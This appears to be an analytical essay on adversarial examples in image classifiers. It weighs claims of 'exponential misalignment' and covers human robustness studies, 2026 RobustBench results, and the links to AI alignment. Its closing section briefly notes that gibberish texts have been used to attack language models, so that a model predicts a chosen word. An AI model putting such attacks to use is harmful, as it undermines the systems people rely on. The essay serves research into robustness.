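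The second estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional set, the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. The median of this ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500, so we can estimate d from the observed ratios. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so large estimates are lower bounds.

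| Set of images | Coordinates | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, one class | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | – |
| Standard ImageNet network, one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – |

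Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not, and they call this exponential misalignment. On their account, the set of images a network confidently classifies as cats fills so much of the cube that any picture of a dog or an airplane is close to that set.

### How much of the dimension is the starting noise

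A million images of random noise would give almost the same numbers. The participation ratio of N such images in D dimensions is about D/(1 + D/N), which is 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 130,800 for ImageNet. By this measure, the samples from standard networks are indistinguishable from the noise they started as. The paper's appendix also reports that these samples have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and that their variances are around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of a uniform random value, 0.083.

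The sampling method makes this outcome unavoidable for a fragile network. Static already has a variance of 0.083 in each of 3,072 directions, or 256 in total. Suppose the moves have an average squared length of 1, compared with an average squared distance of 512 between two random points. Even if every move were along the same line, the participation ratio would stay above 2,700. A network that becomes 90% confident after a short move from static must therefore have a high measured dimension, so the measurement partly reflects the fragility it is meant to explain.

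A different starting point should give a very different dimension estimate. If the search began from photographs of other classes and a tiny change was enough, the samples would vary almost exactly as those photographs do. Their participation ratio would be much nearer 10 than 3,060, even though they would belong to the same set. The appendix repeats the search from natural images for the truck class, but only to measure distance. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them across networks. This supports using noise to compare how far networks' sets are from photographs, but the dimension estimates still have no control.

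Another check in the paper uses CLIP, the network pretrained on captioned images. The set for a caption is all images whose similarity to it is at least 0.6. The participation ratio was above 135,000 for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom", and just as high for a string of random letters, so the measured dimension apparently has little to do with the concept. Typical photographs have a similarity of only about 0.3 to a simple caption, so the set for "cat" excludes ordinary pictures of cats.

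Clean photographs of cats are only a small part of the set of images that a person would call a cat. A cat photograph with faint noise in every pixel still looks like a cat to anyone, so the set extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. A fair comparison with the model's set would sample both in the same way, but nobody can follow the gradient of a person's judgement.

Dimension is also a poor guide to volume. Shrinking a set to a tenth of its width in every direction changes neither estimate, but divides the volume by 10³⁰⁷². A network's ten class sets cannot overlap, because two classes cannot both have probabilities above 90% for the same image. On average, each set therefore fills at most a tenth of the cube, although each has nearly the maximum participation ratio.

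A direct measurement of volume would make the argument much stronger. By the cube inequality, if a set fills only 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the cube, at least half of all points in the cube are within a distance of 8.5 from it. In 3,072 dimensions, that is 38% of the typical distance between two points. The bound of 8.5 does not depend on the set's dimension.

### Dimension, distance and robustness

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simple model, in which the network's set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred on a random point of the D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

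(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes.

1. The difference between the random point and the centre has a variance of 1/6 in each coordinate.
2. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so the whole difference in those directions counts, which gives the first term.
3. In the other d directions, the difference has a length close to √(d/6), by concentration of measure. Treat the ellipsoid as a ball of radius R. The point then has to cover only the part of that length beyond R.

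With semi-axes between 6 and 30, R is about 19.3. In 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid and about 50 for a full-dimensional one in the researchers' simulation. The formula gives 11 in the second case because it uses a ball, which doesn't account for the ellipsoid's short axes. The distance also depends on size as well as dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a squared distance of 468, so it is nearly as far away as a single point.

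The researchers then measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks, with robust accuracies from 0% to 74%. More robust networks had lower-dimensional sets, and those sets were further from random noise. The squared distance was near zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest. The paper plots these trends but doesn't give correlation coefficients. It finds similar trends on ImageNet.

Individual classes do not follow the trend closely. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog set still looked almost full-dimensional despite the network's considerable robustness. In a network with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratio fell to 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Samples from those three sets looked like the animals, whereas most samples from the 18 networks looked like noise. *Stretching Beyond the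 Obvious* (2025) also found that people were better at classifying altered images that a robust network treats as equivalent than altered images that its standard counterpart treats as equivalent.

The trend across networks does not establish that lower dimension causes robustness. Dividing all of a network's raw scores by the same number greater than 1 makes it less confident without changing any label. Robust accuracy stays the same, but fewer images remain in the set above 90% confidence, and the search has to go further to reach that set. Robust networks typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%, while standard networks often exceed 95%, so an image has to be more unusual to pass the 90% threshold on a robust network.

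The search also varied. It more often needed added noise or momentum for robust networks, and it failed for two pairs of network and class. None of the networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension. Training one to do so, with its confidence held fixed, would better test whether robustness follows.

### How robust people are

Human robustness is hard to measure for the same reason the human set is. An attacker can search directly for inputs that fool a network, but experimenters mostly test people on images designed to fool networks.

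Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, found that images which fool many networks also influenced the answers of people who saw them only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle perturbations biased people's choices too. Biasing people's choices is a much weaker effect than making them confidently mistake what a picture shows.

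Two other papers differ on how closely human and network classifications match. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could predict the labels networks gave to a wide range of fooling images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement, which dropped to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answer options. The remaining agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. People can also guess which label a machine would choose without seeing the object themselves.

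*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to providing a human score on a standard benchmark. The team trained a CIFAR-10 network that correctly classified 73.71% of test images under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps. Three team members then classified the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. On average, they classified about 64% of these correctly, and they did substantially better on the unaltered versions. If people would also classify the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%.

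The 90% figure does not measure the robust accuracy of human vision, because the attacks targeted the network. An attack designed for a particular person might reduce that person's accuracy far more. The sample was also tiny, and the raters were familiar with the project.

Bartoldson and colleagues used answers from the raters and GPT-4 to judge that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images no longer clearly showed the object in their label. Most of the 727 were ambiguous, but for 39% of them, the network and most of the human raters gave the same wrong answer. The benchmark counts these agreements as errors because it compares the network's answer with the original label (the corrupted-instance definition).

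So an 8-step attack on a small photograph can change what the photograph shows, although small perturbations are usually assumed not to. The effect seems to depend on which network is attacked. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Guy Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks on adversarially trained networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. As networks become more robust, more of their remaining "errors" may be on images that also mislead people.

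### The best robust accuracy in 2026

Networks remain well below even this rough human score. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports these top results from the leaderboard as of July 2026.

| Benchmark | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
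| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean distance 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4 steps per value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

All four use the method in *MeanSparse* (2024), which takes an adversarially trained network and blocks small variations of its internal signals around their averages. The leaderboard had no network newer than 2024. Newer networks outside the leaderboard could be better, but *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports 67.86% on the first benchmark, with a smaller network. Like other scores measured with attacks, these are upper limits on robustness.

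Robustness also has a cost in ordinary accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers in Bunzel's comparison reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet.

Larger networks and more data may not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic training images. They estimated that matching the human score with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Removing the 727 misleading images raises their own network's score to 79.5% and the estimate for people to 96.5%, so those images account for only part of the gap.

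### Robust networks still disagree with people

Robust accuracy only measures performance on images very close to photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks on images further away. They searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that one network confidently placed in one class and a second network in another, such as a lion and a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

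The other participants' choices predicted a person's answer with about 86% accuracy, while the networks whose disagreement had shaped the picture predicted it with 48.6–51.3% accuracy, no better than chance.

Part of that result follows from the design. The two networks give opposite answers, so each human choice matches exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks had to be about 50%. It is more informative that no network stood out. In a simulation, a network that shared people's judgements scored 85–88% on the pictures made to target it. None of the four scored near that, even on pictures where all ten people agreed.

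Another 17 robust networks avoid this problem because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree more often with people, although a modest relationship could go undetected in such a small group.

The results show that a network can keep its labels stable around photographs and still place class boundaries differently from people. They don't measure how near the closest disagreement is, because these pictures were not small alterations of photographs. The 81.3% also shows that people disagree with one another on such pictures, so "the human classifier" is a simplification, and the disagreement set depends on whose judgement serves as the second classifier.

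### Agreement over all possible inputs

Salvatore and colleagues see adversarial examples as a simpler case of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. An AI system can receive exponentially many images and texts, and people can check its behaviour on only a tiny share of them. Salvatore and colleagues argue that because researchers have failed for more than a decade to make networks match human perception in a task as simple as naming objects, matching human values over all those inputs may be even harder.

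The vision experiments support part of this argument. Training a classifier directly against one narrowly defined attack still leaves about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images vulnerable, including some that also mislead people once altered. Reznik and colleagues' pictures show that success against such an attack does not always carry over to inputs outside its range.

The number of disagreements is a weaker reason for concern. Nearly all possible images are static. Cameras almost never produce such images, people have no settled opinion about them beyond "not a cat", and a system could refuse to label them. The danger from a disagreement depends on how likely the input is to occur, how easily an attacker can find it and what the system does in response, and none of these follows from the dimension of a set.

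The extension to language is a conjecture. Salvatore and colleagues think it likely that, for any given next word, exponentially many gibberish texts would lead a language model to predict it with high probability. They cite earlier work that used such texts to attack language models, but their own measurements cover only images. A test for values would also need a second classifier to judge whether a response is acceptable, and people disagree about that too.
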